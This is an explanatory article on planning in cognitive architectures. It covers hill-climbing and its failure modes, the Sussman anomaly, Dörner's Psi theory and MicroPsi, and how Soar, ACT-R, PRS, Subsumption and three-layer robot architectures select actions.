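# Planning algorithms in cognitive architectures, and how much planning intelligence requires

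## What is planning, and how does hill-climbing do it?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole mind or agent. It specifies how perception, memory, goals, action and learning work together on any task. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimated that around three hundred exist and surveyed 84 of them. Some are models of human psychology, including its errors, while others are meant only to produce capable machines. An architecture is distinct from the agents built with it. Soar, one of the best-known architectures, has no real perceptual system for physical sensors, but Rosie, an agent that runs on Soar, does. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compared ten of the older architectures with language-model agents, in which a large language model acts through tools in a loop and sees the results.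 The paper points out that "planner" can mean a text generator in one system and a task delegator in another, so it is useful to define terms first.

One family of architectures, based on psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, plans by hill-climbing, which means the agent repeatedly takes the single step that seems to bring it closest to its goal. This approach rests on the hypothesis that most real-world planning is simple once an agent perceives its situation well and knows its goal.

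### A robot fetches coffee

The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, has a running example about an office robot called Rob. Rob delivers coffee and mail, and a colleague called Sam wants coffee.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as the planner represents it. Each of Rob's states consists of five facts: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob has mail. No state includes the colour of the carpet, so Rob cannot plan about it. An operator describes an action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. For example, picking up coffee requires Rob to be at the coffee shop without coffee, and afterwards Rob has coffee. The goal is a condition on states, here that Sam no longer wants coffee. Many states satisfy it because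 it doesn't specify anything about the mail. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. Rob's plan is to go to the shop, pick up the coffee, go to Sam's office, and hand over the coffee.

Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, gives the standard notation, which goes back to a planning language of the late 1960s called Strips. A state s is the set of facts that hold. Every action a has three lists of facts: Pre(a), which must hold before the action, Add(a), which the action makes true, and Del(a), which it makes false. If all of Pre(a) holds in s, the action leads to the state

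f(a, s) = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

meaning the old facts, minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. The function f is the planner's world model, the thing an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. In this basic setting the model is exact: the agent knows where it starts, and each action has one certain outcome. Real robots meet people in doorways.

Even an exact model leaves out a lot of detail. Rob's operators, for example, don't specify the angle of the gripper on the cup. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) distinguishes descriptive models, which give an action's conditions and effects, from operational models, which give the commands for performing it. Planners mostly search over descriptive models because searching over operational models would be very slow.

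A heuristic is a quick estimate, h(s), of how far a state is from the goal. While Rob has no coffee, the textbook's heuristic is the distance to the coffee shop plus three, because Rob must still pick up the coffee, get to the office and deliver it. A policy maps situations to actions, such as "at the shop without coffee, pick up coffee". An agent with a good enough policy can fetch coffee without predicting anything. According to Geffner, a programmer can write an agent's responses by hand, the agent can learn them, or the agent can compute them from a model, and only the last of these is planning. Hill-climbing barely qualifies as planning, because it predicts only one step at a time.

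### What it costs to consider everything

Suppose ten actions are available at every step and the goal is ten steps away. There are ten billion possible sequences, and an exhaustive planner may have to try them all. A hill-climber evaluates the ten possible next states, moves to the best one, and repeats, reaching the goal after about 100 evaluations. That figure depends on the heuristic picking a correct step every time.

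The figure of ten billion somewhat overstates the work exhaustive search requires, because many sequences end in the same state and a program can recognise states it has already visited. But the number of states also grows exponentially, since n yes-or-no facts allow up to 2^n states. With 30 facts that is 1,073,741,824 states, and for 100 facts Geffner calculates that a computer generating ten million states a second would need about 4 × 10^15 years. Lookahead falls between hill-climbing and exhaustive search. The agent predicts the results of several actions in a row before choosing the first. With ten actions, looking d steps ahead requires about 10^d evaluations for each step the agent takes, so looking even a few steps ahead soon takes a lot of computation.

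The hill-climbing algorithm itself fits in five lines:

1. Estimate how far the present state is from the goal. If the goal already holds, stop.
2. List every operator whose conditions hold in the present state.
3. Use the world model to predict the state that each operator leads to, and estimate that state's distance from the goal.
4. Pick the operator with the lowest estimate.
5. If that estimate is lower than the present one, carry out the operator and go back to line 1. Otherwise stop.

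In symbols, the agent picks the action a that makes h(f(a, s)) smallest. The name "hill-climbing" comes from problems where a higher score is better, but here h is a distance, so the agent minimizes it. The algorithm keeps no alternatives and never backtracks. A looser version drops the test in line 5 and always moves to the best neighbour, even a worse one, so it does not halt early but may cycle through the same states.

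Hill-climbing can fail in several ways. A local optimum is a non-goal state from which every next step looks worse. A plateau is a stretch of neighbouring states with the same estimate, so the heuristic gives no direction. Rob runs into a plateau if the heuristic merely counts unmet goals. With only one goal, the count stays at 1 until Rob delivers the coffee, so the strict hill-climber stops before its first move. The heuristic could instead use the textbook's estimate until Rob has the coffee, and then the distance to the office plus one. If the office is one move from the shop, this estimate falls with every correct step, and Rob can fetch the coffee with the same five lines.

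Even a small plateau can stop hill-climbing. In a sliding-tile puzzle from lecture slides at UMBC, the number of misplaced tiles along the solution runs 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the algorithm accepts only moves that lower this number, it stops after the first move. It can reach the solution if it also accepts moves that leave the number unchanged.

A dead end is worse than either, because no sequence of actions leads from it to the goal. If Rob tips the last of the coffee down the sink, no later action will help. An agent can often escape from a local optimum by undoing a few steps, which takes time, but it cannot escape from a dead end. Ghallab and colleagues warn of the same risk in a more general scheme, in which an agent plans up to a cutoff, the planning horizon, then acts, observes and plans again. Hill-climbing is this scheme with a horizon of one action.

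### Minsky's case for it, and his doubts

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky imagined a black box with many input dials, one output, and no formula connecting them. Hill-climbing raises the output by turning each dial slightly to find the direction of steepest improvement, moving in that direction, and repeating until improvement stops. He called this a fundamental technique that underlies far more complex systems. Its great advantage is that the effort of finding the direction grows only linearly with the number of dials, whereas most interesting problems get exponentially harder as variables are added.

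Minsky agreed that false peaks could trap a climber, but he thought the main trouble with really difficult problems was finding any significant peak at all. Small changes usually make no difference to the score, and occasionally one makes an enormous difference, so the landscape is mostly flat tablelands, or "mesas". Rob's unmet-goal count shows the same pattern on a small scale. Minsky's own example was a program by Friedberg that tried to learn to write simple computer programs by rewarding individual instructions. It took on the order of a thousand times longer than pure chance would have, partly because changing one instruction at a time is too small a step when nearly every program is equally worthless. Minsky allowed that a climber might still succeed there if someone found a different way of deciding which attempts count as neighbours.

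Minsky's remedy for hard problems was to divide them. If each step has ten branches and the solution is twenty steps long, a search may need 10^20 trials. Four well-placed subgoals cut the path into five stretches of four steps, each needing at most 10^4 trials, for a total of 5 × 10^4. Minsky concluded that almost any ability to plan would be worthwhile on a difficult problem, and that simple, unitary schemes for intelligence would fail "rather sharply" at some modest level of difficulty. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the work of finding the subgoals, which may be most of the total. He also had few working programs to support his forecast about simple schemes. Minsky wrote that people "rarely solve a tricky problem by a steady climb toward success", but he allowed that a steady climb at one level of description might look like a sudden insight at a lower one.

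### Three blocks

A very small problem is enough to defeat a hill-climber. Three blocks stand on a table, C on top of A, and B by itself. The agent can move one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of it, either to the table or onto another clear block. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Let the score be the number of goals already met, out of two. There are three possible first moves:

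| Situation | Goals met | Moves still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 |
| After moving C to the table | 0 | 2 |
| After moving C onto B | 0 | 3 |
| After moving B onto C | 1 | 4 |

The hill-climber moves B onto C because no other move raises the score. This is also the only first move that takes the agent further from the goal. The tower is now B, C, A from top to bottom, but A has to end up on top. The only move available is to put B back on the table, which would lower the score to 0, so the agent stops with one of its two goals met. A three-step plan would have met both: move C to the table, B onto C, then A onto B.

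The puzzle is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who wrote about a block-stacking program called HACKER in his 1973 MIT thesis, though Schuurmans and Patrascu's lecture notes, *Planning Algorithms*, credit it to Allen Brown. It also causes trouble for agents that don't hill-climb but work on one goal at a time. If such an agent starts with the goal of putting A on B, it moves C away and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again before it can put B on C. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, reported that the problem solvers of the day, which found a difference from the goal and chose an action to reduce it, could not handle certain interactions of this kind.

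The agent would not need much more machinery. The looser version of hill-climbing, which always moves to the best neighbour, puts B on C and takes it off again forever. Geffner describes a variant, Learning Real-Time A*, that differs by a single line: before leaving a state, the agent replaces that state's estimate with the cost of the step plus the estimate for the state it is about to enter. If the estimate starts as the number of unmet goals, then after the agent has put B on C and taken it off once, the estimate for the bad tower has risen from 1 to 3, and the agent moves C instead. Looking two steps ahead also works. If the agent judges each first move by the most goals it can have met after the second, putting B on C scores 0 and moving C to the table scores 1. The agent can also keep looking one step ahead and change the scoring. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta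 and Nau, 1992) shows that a simple hill-climbing strategy can cope with goal interactions like these.

### Three meanings of "simple"

The claim that planning is simple can mean three things: the algorithm is simple, just a few lines with no memory and no backtracking; the horizon is short, so the agent only has to think a step or two ahead; or the problem is easy, so some method finds a plan with little work. People often confuse these claims, but the blocks problem shows that they are different. It is an easy problem, because three blocks can stand in only thirteen arrangements and exhaustive search finishes almost immediately, yet a simple algorithm still fails on it. A long plan, on the other hand, may need only a simple algorithm and a short horizon. A robot walking down a very long corridor can carry out a thousand-step plan with the simplest algorithm, looking one step ahead at a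 time.

A simple algorithm may also succeed because the hard work is done elsewhere, in the heuristic or in earlier training. With a perfect heuristic, Geffner notes, search goes straight to the goal, but computing that heuristic is as hard as solving the original problem. Similarly, an agent with a learned policy may need no lookahead when it acts, but only after a great deal of training. So before concluding that a task is easy because a greedy planner does well on it, we should ask how much work went into the heuristic and who supplied it. And finding that people look only a few moves ahead doesn't show how hard their problems are, or how elaborate a procedure they run within those moves.

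How elaborate does a planner have to be for an agent to act intelligently in the real world? As agents become more capable, do they need more elaborate planners, or mainly better perception, heuristics and problem descriptions?

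## Why does the Psi architecture plan by hill-climbing?

Dietrich Dörner developed Psi theory at the University of Bamberg to explain how thinking, feeling and wanting work together. He thought it was a mistake to study them separately, because someone who gets stuck on a problem also gets annoyed, and may start trying to avoid looking foolish instead of trying to solve it. *PSI* (Dörner and Güss, 2013) lists planning as only one of the means of satisfying five basic human needs, alongside perception, memory and action.

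Two later systems borrowed from the theory. Joscha Bach began building MicroPsi, a version for computer science, in 2003. OpenPsi is part of OpenCog, an open-source AI project led by Ben Goertzel.

### Drives, goals and triplets

In *Das Leben von Ψ* ("The Life of Psi"), Dörner, Schaub and Detje describe a simulated agent, also called Psi. It is a steam engine on wheels, on an island with 45 places, each with a different combination of features such as trees, bushes, puddles and caves. The engine uses up water and fuel, so it has to keep finding more. It can move in eight compass directions, approach or back away from objects, and handle them in five ways, such as shaking or hammering. Some moves work only under certain conditions, and in some places falling rocks damage the engine.

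Each need works like a tank with a target level. The further the level has dropped, and the longer it has been low, the stronger the drive to refill it. Psi also has needs for certainty, which falls when its predictions fail, and for competence, which falls when its actions fail. To choose which need to pursue, Psi multiplies the strength of each need by the expected chance of satisfying it and picks the one with the largest product. Suppose thirst has a strength of 0.8 and the chance of finding water is 30%, while hunger has a strength of 0.5 and the chance of finding fuel is 70%. The products are 0.24 and 0.35, so the engine looks for fuel even though its thirst is stronger.

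The winning drive also supplies the goal, which is a remembered situation where Psi satisfied that need before. In the same way, a person who has eaten at the sausage stand in Coburg's market square will think of it when they are hungry again. So nobody has to give Psi a goal, whereas a programmer had to tell Rob, the office robot, about Sam's coffee.

Only one motive rules Psi at a time, which makes planning easier. Psi never has to plan for two needs at once, and conflicts between goals like those in the three-blocks problem mostly don't come up. *MicroPsi* (Bach, Bauer and Vuine, 2007) adds that an agent may still take an opportunity to satisfy another need along the way. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) calls a single ruling motive an oversimplification that suits simple animals better than people or advanced AI.

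Psi builds its plans from triplets of a situation, an action and an expected result. For example, when there is a teacup and Psi moves its hand towards it, it expects to feel the handle. A triplet holds much the same information as a Strips operator, but Psi learns its triplets from experience, and they can have gaps. Psi keeps a running record of what it perceives and does. Most of the record fades quickly, but when a need rises or falls, Psi strengthens the entries from just before, so it remembers sequences that led to water or damage. Bach's slides, *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (2016), equate the situations leading up to a goal with a plan.

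Forgetting matters for planning because it leaves Psi with a world model that is missing many links. In the formulas Dörner and colleagues give, a link in memory has a strength s between 0 and 1. Each use raises it to (√s + V)², and each unit of time lowers it to √(s² − Z), where V and Z are constants. In their example Z is 0.02, so an unused link of strength 0.9 lasts about forty units of time, and one of strength 0.2 lasts two.

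### A thirsty agent with a blocked path

Suppose thirst becomes Psi's active motive while it is at a place called North Dunes. Psi remembers three places with water: Hazel Wood, an ancient grave and a patch of steppe. Dörner and colleagues write out what happens next as if the engine were thinking aloud.

It first searches its memory for a complete route and finds one that goes north, northeast, then southwest to Hazel Wood. But the move north doesn't have the expected result, so the route is useless.

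Psi now tries to build a new route from separate triplets. It picks an action it can take at North Dunes, predicts the result, and uses that result as the starting point for another action. It continues until it predicts a situation that resembles a goal or can't think of another action. Going east should lead to another patch of steppe, but going southwest from there doesn't help, so Psi restarts the plan from North Dunes and considers going south. That should lead to South Wood, and going west from there should lead to the grave, which completes the plan. Psi tries to go south, but this move fails too.

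Psi's last resort is trial and error, favoring actions it hasn't yet tried in that place. Going northeast achieves nothing. Going west takes it to a stretch of coast, where it searches its memory again for a way to any of the three goals.

This order is called the Rasmussen ladder, after the Danish psychologist Jens Rasmussen. In the summary by Bach and colleagues, an agent whose planning fails can also switch to another motive. This follows from the multiplication above, because repeated failures reduce the expected chance of finding water, and hunger can then replace thirst as the current motive even while the water level keeps dropping. A parameter called the selection threshold protects the current motive so that the agent doesn't switch all the time.

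Other parameters determine how thoroughly Psi searches. The most important for planning is the resolution level, the accuracy with which it compares situations. Strong needs raise Psi's general activation, which tends to lower the resolution. Psi then treats similar things as identical. It may conclude that it has reached the goal when it has only come close, or try an action whose conditions don't hold. It also considers fewer branches, so its plans become short, coarse and risky. According to Bach, such parameters are meant to control the width and depth of mental operations and reduce their complexity.

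Low competence makes Psi hesitate and plan for longer before acting. But a long search without success lowers competence further, and eventually Psi gives up planning altogether.

Planning this way can go badly. In the episode that opens *Das Leben von Ψ*, a thirsty Psi can't find a route to water, starts trying things more or less blindly, and gets hurt by falling rocks in a place it knows and would normally avoid.

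### How much of this is hill-climbing?

Psi generally chooses the action whose final result most resembles the goal, as a hill-climber does when its heuristic is dissimilarity to the goal. But Psi predicted two moves before it went south, and when its first option failed, it went back and tried another. A strict hill-climber would do neither. Psi's procedure is closer to a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it can and then backs up, except that Psi prefers promising lines and gives up sooner.

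Goertzel's group uses the label "hill-climbing" in its descriptions of Psi. In a 2011 paper on OpenPsi, Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller wrote that Psi uses "a fairly simple hill-climbing planner" (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks). The 2014 book applies the same description to MicroPsi.

Bach and colleagues, who built MicroPsi, instead listed means-ends analysis among the abilities of its agents. In means-ends analysis, an agent finds a difference between the present state and the goal and chooses an operator that reduces it. If it can't use the operator yet, it makes meeting the operator's missing conditions a subgoal. One successful sequence on Dörner's island is to approach an object, shake it, take something and back away. If the object is a hazel bush and Psi needs nuts, a means-ends planner could reason backwards that it must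 shake the bush before taking nuts, and approach the bush before shaking it. A hill-climber would approach the bush only if being near it already looked like progress. The two methods agree when every useful action is available immediately, but can differ a lot otherwise.

Other descriptions of MicroPsi are vaguer about planning. Bach's 2016 slides mention only "simple planning" and the execution of hierarchical plans. An undated MicroPsi Project web page lists planning first among planned enhancements, so at least one version of the software probably had little or no planning.

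OpenPsi does even less planning. Cai, Goertzel and colleagues present it in *OpenPsi* as a model of emotion, which they used to control a virtual robot in a game. In a 2020 thread called *Goal Planning* on OpenCog's mailing list, a student asked which module handled planning. Goertzel answered that OpenPsi selects actions but does no planning "except at the trivial level". The project had abandoned a separate planner without replacing it.

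So there is no single Psi planner. "Hill-climbing" reasonably describes how Dörner's agent ranks its options, but it is misleading for the whole search, and it is unclear how well the term fits MicroPsi.

### The hypothesis and who holds it

In the 2011 paper, Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller attribute to Psi theory the view that "most real-life planning an organism needs to do is fairly simple", provided that the organism already has suitable goals and the right way of representing what it perceives. The 2014 book repeats this sentence word for word. Neither passage cites a work by Dörner or Bach for the claim, and because Goertzel and Geisweiller co-wrote both, the repetition is not independent evidence that Dörner held this view.

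Dörner and colleagues make a related argument about the theory as a whole, which is that a few very simple processes, working on a single kind of memory and combined in many ways, can produce very complicated behaviour. That claim concerns mechanisms, whereas the hypothesis concerns the problems organisms face. A simple mechanism might still cope badly with hard problems, as people often do.

In the same sentence, Goertzel and his co-authors also mention that advanced intelligence may need a more complex planner. They write "it's hypothesized" without saying who holds the hypothesis, but it matches their own design. OpenCog took over Psi's account of motivation, but the 2011 paper assigns planning to a probabilistic logic engine that has no direct counterpart in Psi. Nine years later, Goertzel told the student that the engine could serve as the basis for a planner, but that somebody still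 had to build the planner.

Dörner and Bach also saw limits to the simple planner, but different ones. Dörner and colleagues write that their agent's search doesn't capture the core of what people call thinking, because the agent can't examine its own strategies and change them. Bach and colleagues write that, in Psi theory, many advanced ways of solving problems can't be modelled adequately without language. Neither point implies that an advanced agent needs a better search algorithm. A person who can describe a problem in words might find a better representation of it, and then need very little search.

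A weakness of the hypothesis is its condition about having the right representations. On the island, Psi judges its progress partly by how much a situation resembles the goal, but a place with a puddle and a hazel bush may look very much like the water hole and be on the other side of the island. If Psi instead stored the number of moves from each place to the nearest water, a strict hill-climber could go straight there, as long as the paths stayed open. A defender of the hypothesis could say that only the second representation was "right", and could explain away any other failure in the same way. But working out those distances beforehand is most of the planning. A fair test would have to fix the representation in advance, for instance as what an animal can perceive and remember, and then measure how often a simple planner fails.

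The wording also limits the hypothesis to most of the planning that organisms do. This includes finding water and perhaps fetching coffee. A simple planner's inability to schedule an airline's flights would not count against the hypothesis.

### Reasons for keeping the planner simple

Dörner wanted a theory with few parts, so Psi uses one basic operation for both memory search and planning. The agent spreads activation from the present situation to everything linked with it, and keeps only the actions. It then spreads activation backwards from the goal. If the two activations meet at an action, that action leads from the present situation to the goal. More complicated searches are sequences of such steps. Bach and colleagues call the theory's problem-solving strategies "parsimonious".

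Psychological realism is another reason. Dörner, who also ran experiments on how people manage complex systems, was trying to explain human behaviour, including its failures. A planner that always found the shortest route would be a worse model of a frightened person than one that forgets things and rushes. The gaps in Psi's memory are also seen as a benefit, since an agent that plans with incomplete schemas sometimes finds a creative solution by mistake.

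Psi also relies on learned routines. It plans only when it can't remember a complete route, so an experienced agent in a stable environment will rarely need to plan. This is probably the best argument for a simple planner, but it doesn't show that the remaining cases are easy. They may well be harder than average, because familiar methods have already failed.

Saving computing time can't have been much of a reason for hill-climbing on this island. With 45 places and eight directions, there are at most 360 moves between places. A program that remembered the whole island could check all of them almost instantly, although the objects and their conditions would add more states. So the island isn't evidence that hill-climbing is needed to keep planning time manageable, or that it would be enough in a larger world.

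Convenience probably also explains part of the choice. Dörner and colleagues write that Psi finds plans by forward chaining "at the moment", which suggests that they expected to add other methods. Bach and colleagues call the theory largely qualitative, which they consider useful for thinking about the mind, but they point out that a working model also needs definite algorithms and parameter settings. They criticise Dörner's programs for leaving most of these unspecified. Anyone who wanted a running agent had to choose a planning algorithm, and a simple one was quick to write. That would be a sensible decision for a project mainly about emotion and motivation, but it isn't evidence about how hard planning is.

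### What the experiments covered

Dörner's group compared the theory's emotion model with people solving complex problems. Bach and colleagues call the evaluation successful and say that hardly any other cognitive architecture has an emotion model validated in this way. But the planner was only one component of the agents in those comparisons. An agent's resemblance to a person under stress may come from the parameters that change its behaviour, and an agent with the same parameters but a different planner might have resembled people equally well.

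The experiments in Bach and colleagues' own paper are about perception. They trained a program to recognise eight kinds of shape and tested it on 50 examples of each. It was more accurate than methods of similar speed, and only a very slow comparison with every stored example did better. The program didn't have to plan anything, so the experiments are relevant to the hypothesis only in that an agent needs to recognise objects before a planner can be useful to it.

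Bach's book *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence* (2009) doesn't settle the question either. Its series editor, Frank Ritter, wrote that its models "are not presented as validated cognitive models", but as theoretical explorations. A direct test would replace only the planner's search and keep the drives, memory and parameters the same. If agents with a more thorough planner lived on islands much larger than Dörner's and kept themselves supplied with water and fuel no better than the original agents, that would be good evidence that simple planning is enough for this kind of life.

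## How do other cognitive architectures choose what to do next?

Hill-climbing is unusual. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey of 84 architectures gives only MicroPsi as an example. A much more common method is task decomposition, in which the agent splits a goal into subgoals and keeps splitting until it reaches actions it can perform. Very few architectures rely on classical planning alone, working out all the steps before carrying out any, and the survey names only OSCAR and IMPRINT. Purely reactive systems, which never predict anything, are also rare. Most designs mix some planning with a quick way of picking the best next action, and many add reflexes for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

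The survey counts what designers built and doesn't measure what worked best. The reasons for mixing methods are easier to see in how individual systems handle a task. Suppose a robot in an office has to fetch a cup from the kitchen, and the kitchen door is closed.

### Working backwards from the cup

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. It uses means-ends analysis, choosing operators that reduce the differences between the current state and the goal, starting with the most important difference. The programmer supplies a table of which operators reduce which kinds of difference. If no operator works for a subgoal, the program abandons that subgoal and tries another.

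The robot doesn't have the cup, so the program looks up grasping, which requires being next to the cup. Getting there requires an open door, and opening the door requires standing in front of it. The robot can already walk to the door, so the plan is complete: walk to the door, open it, walk to the cup, and grasp it. A hill-climber that measured the robot's straight-line distance to the cup would stop at the door, because opening it doesn't bring the robot any nearer to the cup.

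The program retrieves operators from the table and searches only when several could help and it has to try them in turn, so a good table leaves little to search. Anderson (1993) argued that people solve problems mainly by means-ends analysis. If he was right, psychological realism is a reason to choose means-ends analysis over hill-climbing.

### Soar searches when its rules run out

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle of Soar, which Newell helped design in the early 1980s. After new perceptions arrive, rules fire in parallel to describe the situation, propose operators and compare them. A fixed procedure then selects one operator, and more rules carry it out. If the rules settle the choice, Soar doesn't look ahead.

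Soar reaches an impasse when its rules propose no operator, when they propose several but give no basis for choosing between them, or when no rule can carry out the selected operator. Soar has no dedicated planning module. It responds to an impasse by opening a substate, a separate workspace where it reasons about the problem using the same cycle.

In the cup task, the robot might select an operator called "fetch". No rule performs fetching directly, so a substate opens, in which rules propose finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. The robot recalls the cup's last known location from memory. So far it has only retrieved knowledge. But if the office has two exits and no rule favours either, the tie opens a new substate, where the robot uses its models of the two moves to imagine where each one leads. It can prefer the exit that brings it closer to the kitchen, which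 is one step of hill-climbing, or continue imagining moves until it has a complete route. According to Laird, the form of the search depends on what the agent knows about how to judge states.

Once the substate produces an answer, Soar stores it as a new rule through a process called chunking. Soar traces back through the reasoning to find which facts about the original situation the answer depended on. These facts become the rule's conditions, and the answer becomes its action. The new rule might be "when leaving this office for the kitchen, prefer the east exit". On the next trip the rule fires immediately, so there is no tie and the robot doesn't search.

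The rule can contain mistakes from the reasoning behind it. If the robot's map wrongly showed a way through from the east exit, chunking would produce a rule that repeated the mistake. Chunking also requires reasoning that gives the same answer every time, so Soar doesn't use it for choices based on numerical preferences. Instead, Soar uses reinforcement learning to raise or lower those preferences according to later rewards.

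Soar can also abandon a search that has become pointless. In Laird's example, an agent is deciding which of several blocks to add to a tower when a person takes away all but one. The rules withdraw the other proposals, which ends the tie and removes the substate. An agent short of time can instead choose at random.

### ACT-R relies on experience

ACT-R is mainly a model of human cognition. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues) describes separate modules for perception, movement, goals and memory. Each module places small pieces of information in a buffer, and rules respond to patterns in the buffers. Only one rule can fire at a time. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that which rule fires depends on how well it matches the buffers and on its utility, a number that ACT-R learns from experience.

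In the version of ACT-R from 1998, the utility of rule i was

U_i = P_i G − C_i + noise,

where P_i is the probability of reaching the goal after the rule fires, G is the value of the goal measured in time, and C_i is the average time it takes to get there. ACT-R estimated P_i and C_i from past successes, failures and effort. Current versions update utilities from rewards instead.

In the cup task, a rule first tries to retrieve the cup's location from memory. As Fan and Lan note, whether and how quickly a memory is retrieved depends on its activation, which reflects how recently and how often the agent has used it. At the closed door, two rules might match, one for turning the handle and one for knocking and waiting. Say the goal is worth 60 seconds. If turning the handle has worked 80% of the time and takes 10 seconds on average, its utility is 48 − 10 = 38, ignoring noise. If knocking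 has worked 95% of the time but takes 30 seconds, its utility is 57 − 30 = 27. The robot will usually turn the handle, without predicting what happens next. The utilities summarise what usually happened on earlier occasions, so they serve as a heuristic. If someone has started locking the door, the robot will still tend to turn the handle until that has failed a few times.

A modeller could still write rules that make ACT-R imagine a sequence of moves. But its few buffers can't hold many imagined states, so it has to keep storing them in long-term memory and retrieving them. Laird considers planning harder to achieve in ACT-R than in Soar for reasons like this. Planning this way would also be slow, because selecting and applying a rule takes about 50 milliseconds in models of people. With ten actions available at each step, looking three steps ahead means predicting 1,110 states (10 + 100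 + 1,000), which would take about 55 seconds even at one rule per state. That slowness may be realistic for a model of human thought.

ACT-R's counterpart to chunking merges two rules that fire in succession. For instance, "retrieve the cup's location from memory" and "go to the retrieved location" can become "to get the cup, go to the kitchen". The merged rule starts with a low utility, so ACT-R uses it in place of the original two only after recreating it several times. A Soar agent normally has to learn a rule only once.

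### A library of plans

An agent can also get its plans from people. *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) describes the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which has a database of beliefs, a set of goals and a library of procedures. Each procedure has a condition for when it is useful and consists mostly of subgoals. PRS finds the procedures that fit its current goals and beliefs, chooses one, carries out the next step, and checks again. It doesn't work out the details of later steps until it reaches them.

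Georgeff and Lansky imagined a robot on a space station fetching a wrench for an astronaut. If a warning light came on along the way, the robot would put off the errand, deal with the fault and then go back for the wrench. They tested much of this on a real robot called Flakey. It planned a route to a room, left the room it was in, followed hallways and avoided obstacles. When a person typed in a simulated jet malfunction, Flakey interrupted its work to diagnose the fault.

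PRS does some search, because it works out a route from a map of rooms and corridors. But the map is very coarse, so the route consists of instructions like "go to the end of the corridor, turn right, then take the third room on the left". Other procedures handle doorways and obstacles as they come up. If a PRS robot that needed a cup came to a closed door, it would retrieve a procedure for closed doors, provided someone had written one. The people who write the library do much of the planning in advance, and the robot may be helpless in a situation they didn't foresee.

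### Robots without plans

In the mid-1980s, most AI researchers thought that a robot should build a model of the world from its sensors, plan using the model, and then carry out the plan. Rodney Brooks at MIT rejected the plans and the symbolic model. His Subsumption architecture has layers, each a network of very simple machines connected by wires. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains that a higher layer affects a lower one only by replacing the signal on one of its wires. A bottom layer might steer the robot away from obstacles, while a layer above it makes the robot wander and another steers it towards anything that looks like a cup.

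Such a robot treats a closed kitchen door as a wall and will probably wander past it. A programmer could add a layer that pushes any door handle the robot detects, but then the robot would open every door it came across, whether or not it needed a cup. The robot retrieves no memories and simulates no moves. It searches by driving around until a cup comes into view, which can work in a small office but is slow in a large building and dangerous near a staircase.

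The early robots were impressively fast at getting around without collisions. The most ambitious, Herbert, looked for soda cans in an office and tried to bring them back. According to Gat, there is no record of Herbert completing the task flawlessly. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, whom Gat quotes, found that small changes to a low layer could force them to redesign the whole controller, and that similar situations could require different actions depending on context. For example, a robot standing in the kitchen doorway should go in if it still needs to fetch a cup and leave if it already has one.

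Gat contrasts Herbert with a small robot called Tooth, built in 1989, which collected styrofoam coffee cups and took them to a light bulb. Tooth had two processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each, and it ran dozens of trials without failing. Like Herbert, it had layers, but the higher ones gave the lower ones instructions instead of overriding their signals. Gat was promoting a rival to Subsumption and admits the comparison is a little unfair, because Herbert used a much more demanding vision system. Tooth shows that a machine can fetch cups reliably without planning, though it couldn't fetch anything else unless someone rewrote its program.

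### A slow planner above fast skills

Around 1990, at least three groups arrived at similar ways of giving robots new tasks without making them stop and plan at every obstacle. Their architectures have three layers that run at the same time. In Gat's version, a controller runs skills, such as following a wall, that link sensors directly to motors. A sequencer chooses which skill to use next and keeps a record of what has happened. It normally does no search, because it has to keep up with events. A deliberator does any slow computation, such as planning.

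Gat describes a robot called Alfred, which entered two events at a 1993 contest. In one, it had to leave an office through whichever of three doors was open. It tried each door in turn, without planning. In the other, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a complete map of the maze but not its starting position. It followed the walls and recorded its turns until they matched only one place on the map, then planned its routes by exhaustive search. Alfred couldn't detect the coffeepot, so people had to tell it when it was close. Alfred was still the only robot to complete the event. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days.

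Exhaustive search was fast enough because the map contained only the maze. The lower layers dealt with chairs, wheel slippage and false sonar echoes, so the map didn't include them. Gat calls Alfred's planning algorithms "trivial and uninteresting" and considers this a strength of the architecture.

Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues describe a similar architecture, 3T, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents*. Its planner might plan for a repair robot on a space station to go to a site, attach itself, unload a camera and detach. The sequencer fills in the details of each step. In another of their examples, a robot attaches itself to a hull with a magnet if the hull contains iron and with a gripper if it doesn't.

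In many of their projects, Bonasso and colleagues didn't use the planner. One was a robotic wheelchair whose user could press a button to make it follow a hallway. That project is weak evidence that planning is unnecessary, since the user decided where to go and in what order.

### A simulated animal that ignores things

Some designers of reactive systems wanted every behaviour to stay active all the time, so that the agent would never miss anything important. Bryson tested this idea in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, using a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell built to compare such systems. In this world, a small male animal has to eat, drink, keep clean, sleep in its den, and avoid predators and other hazards. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it.

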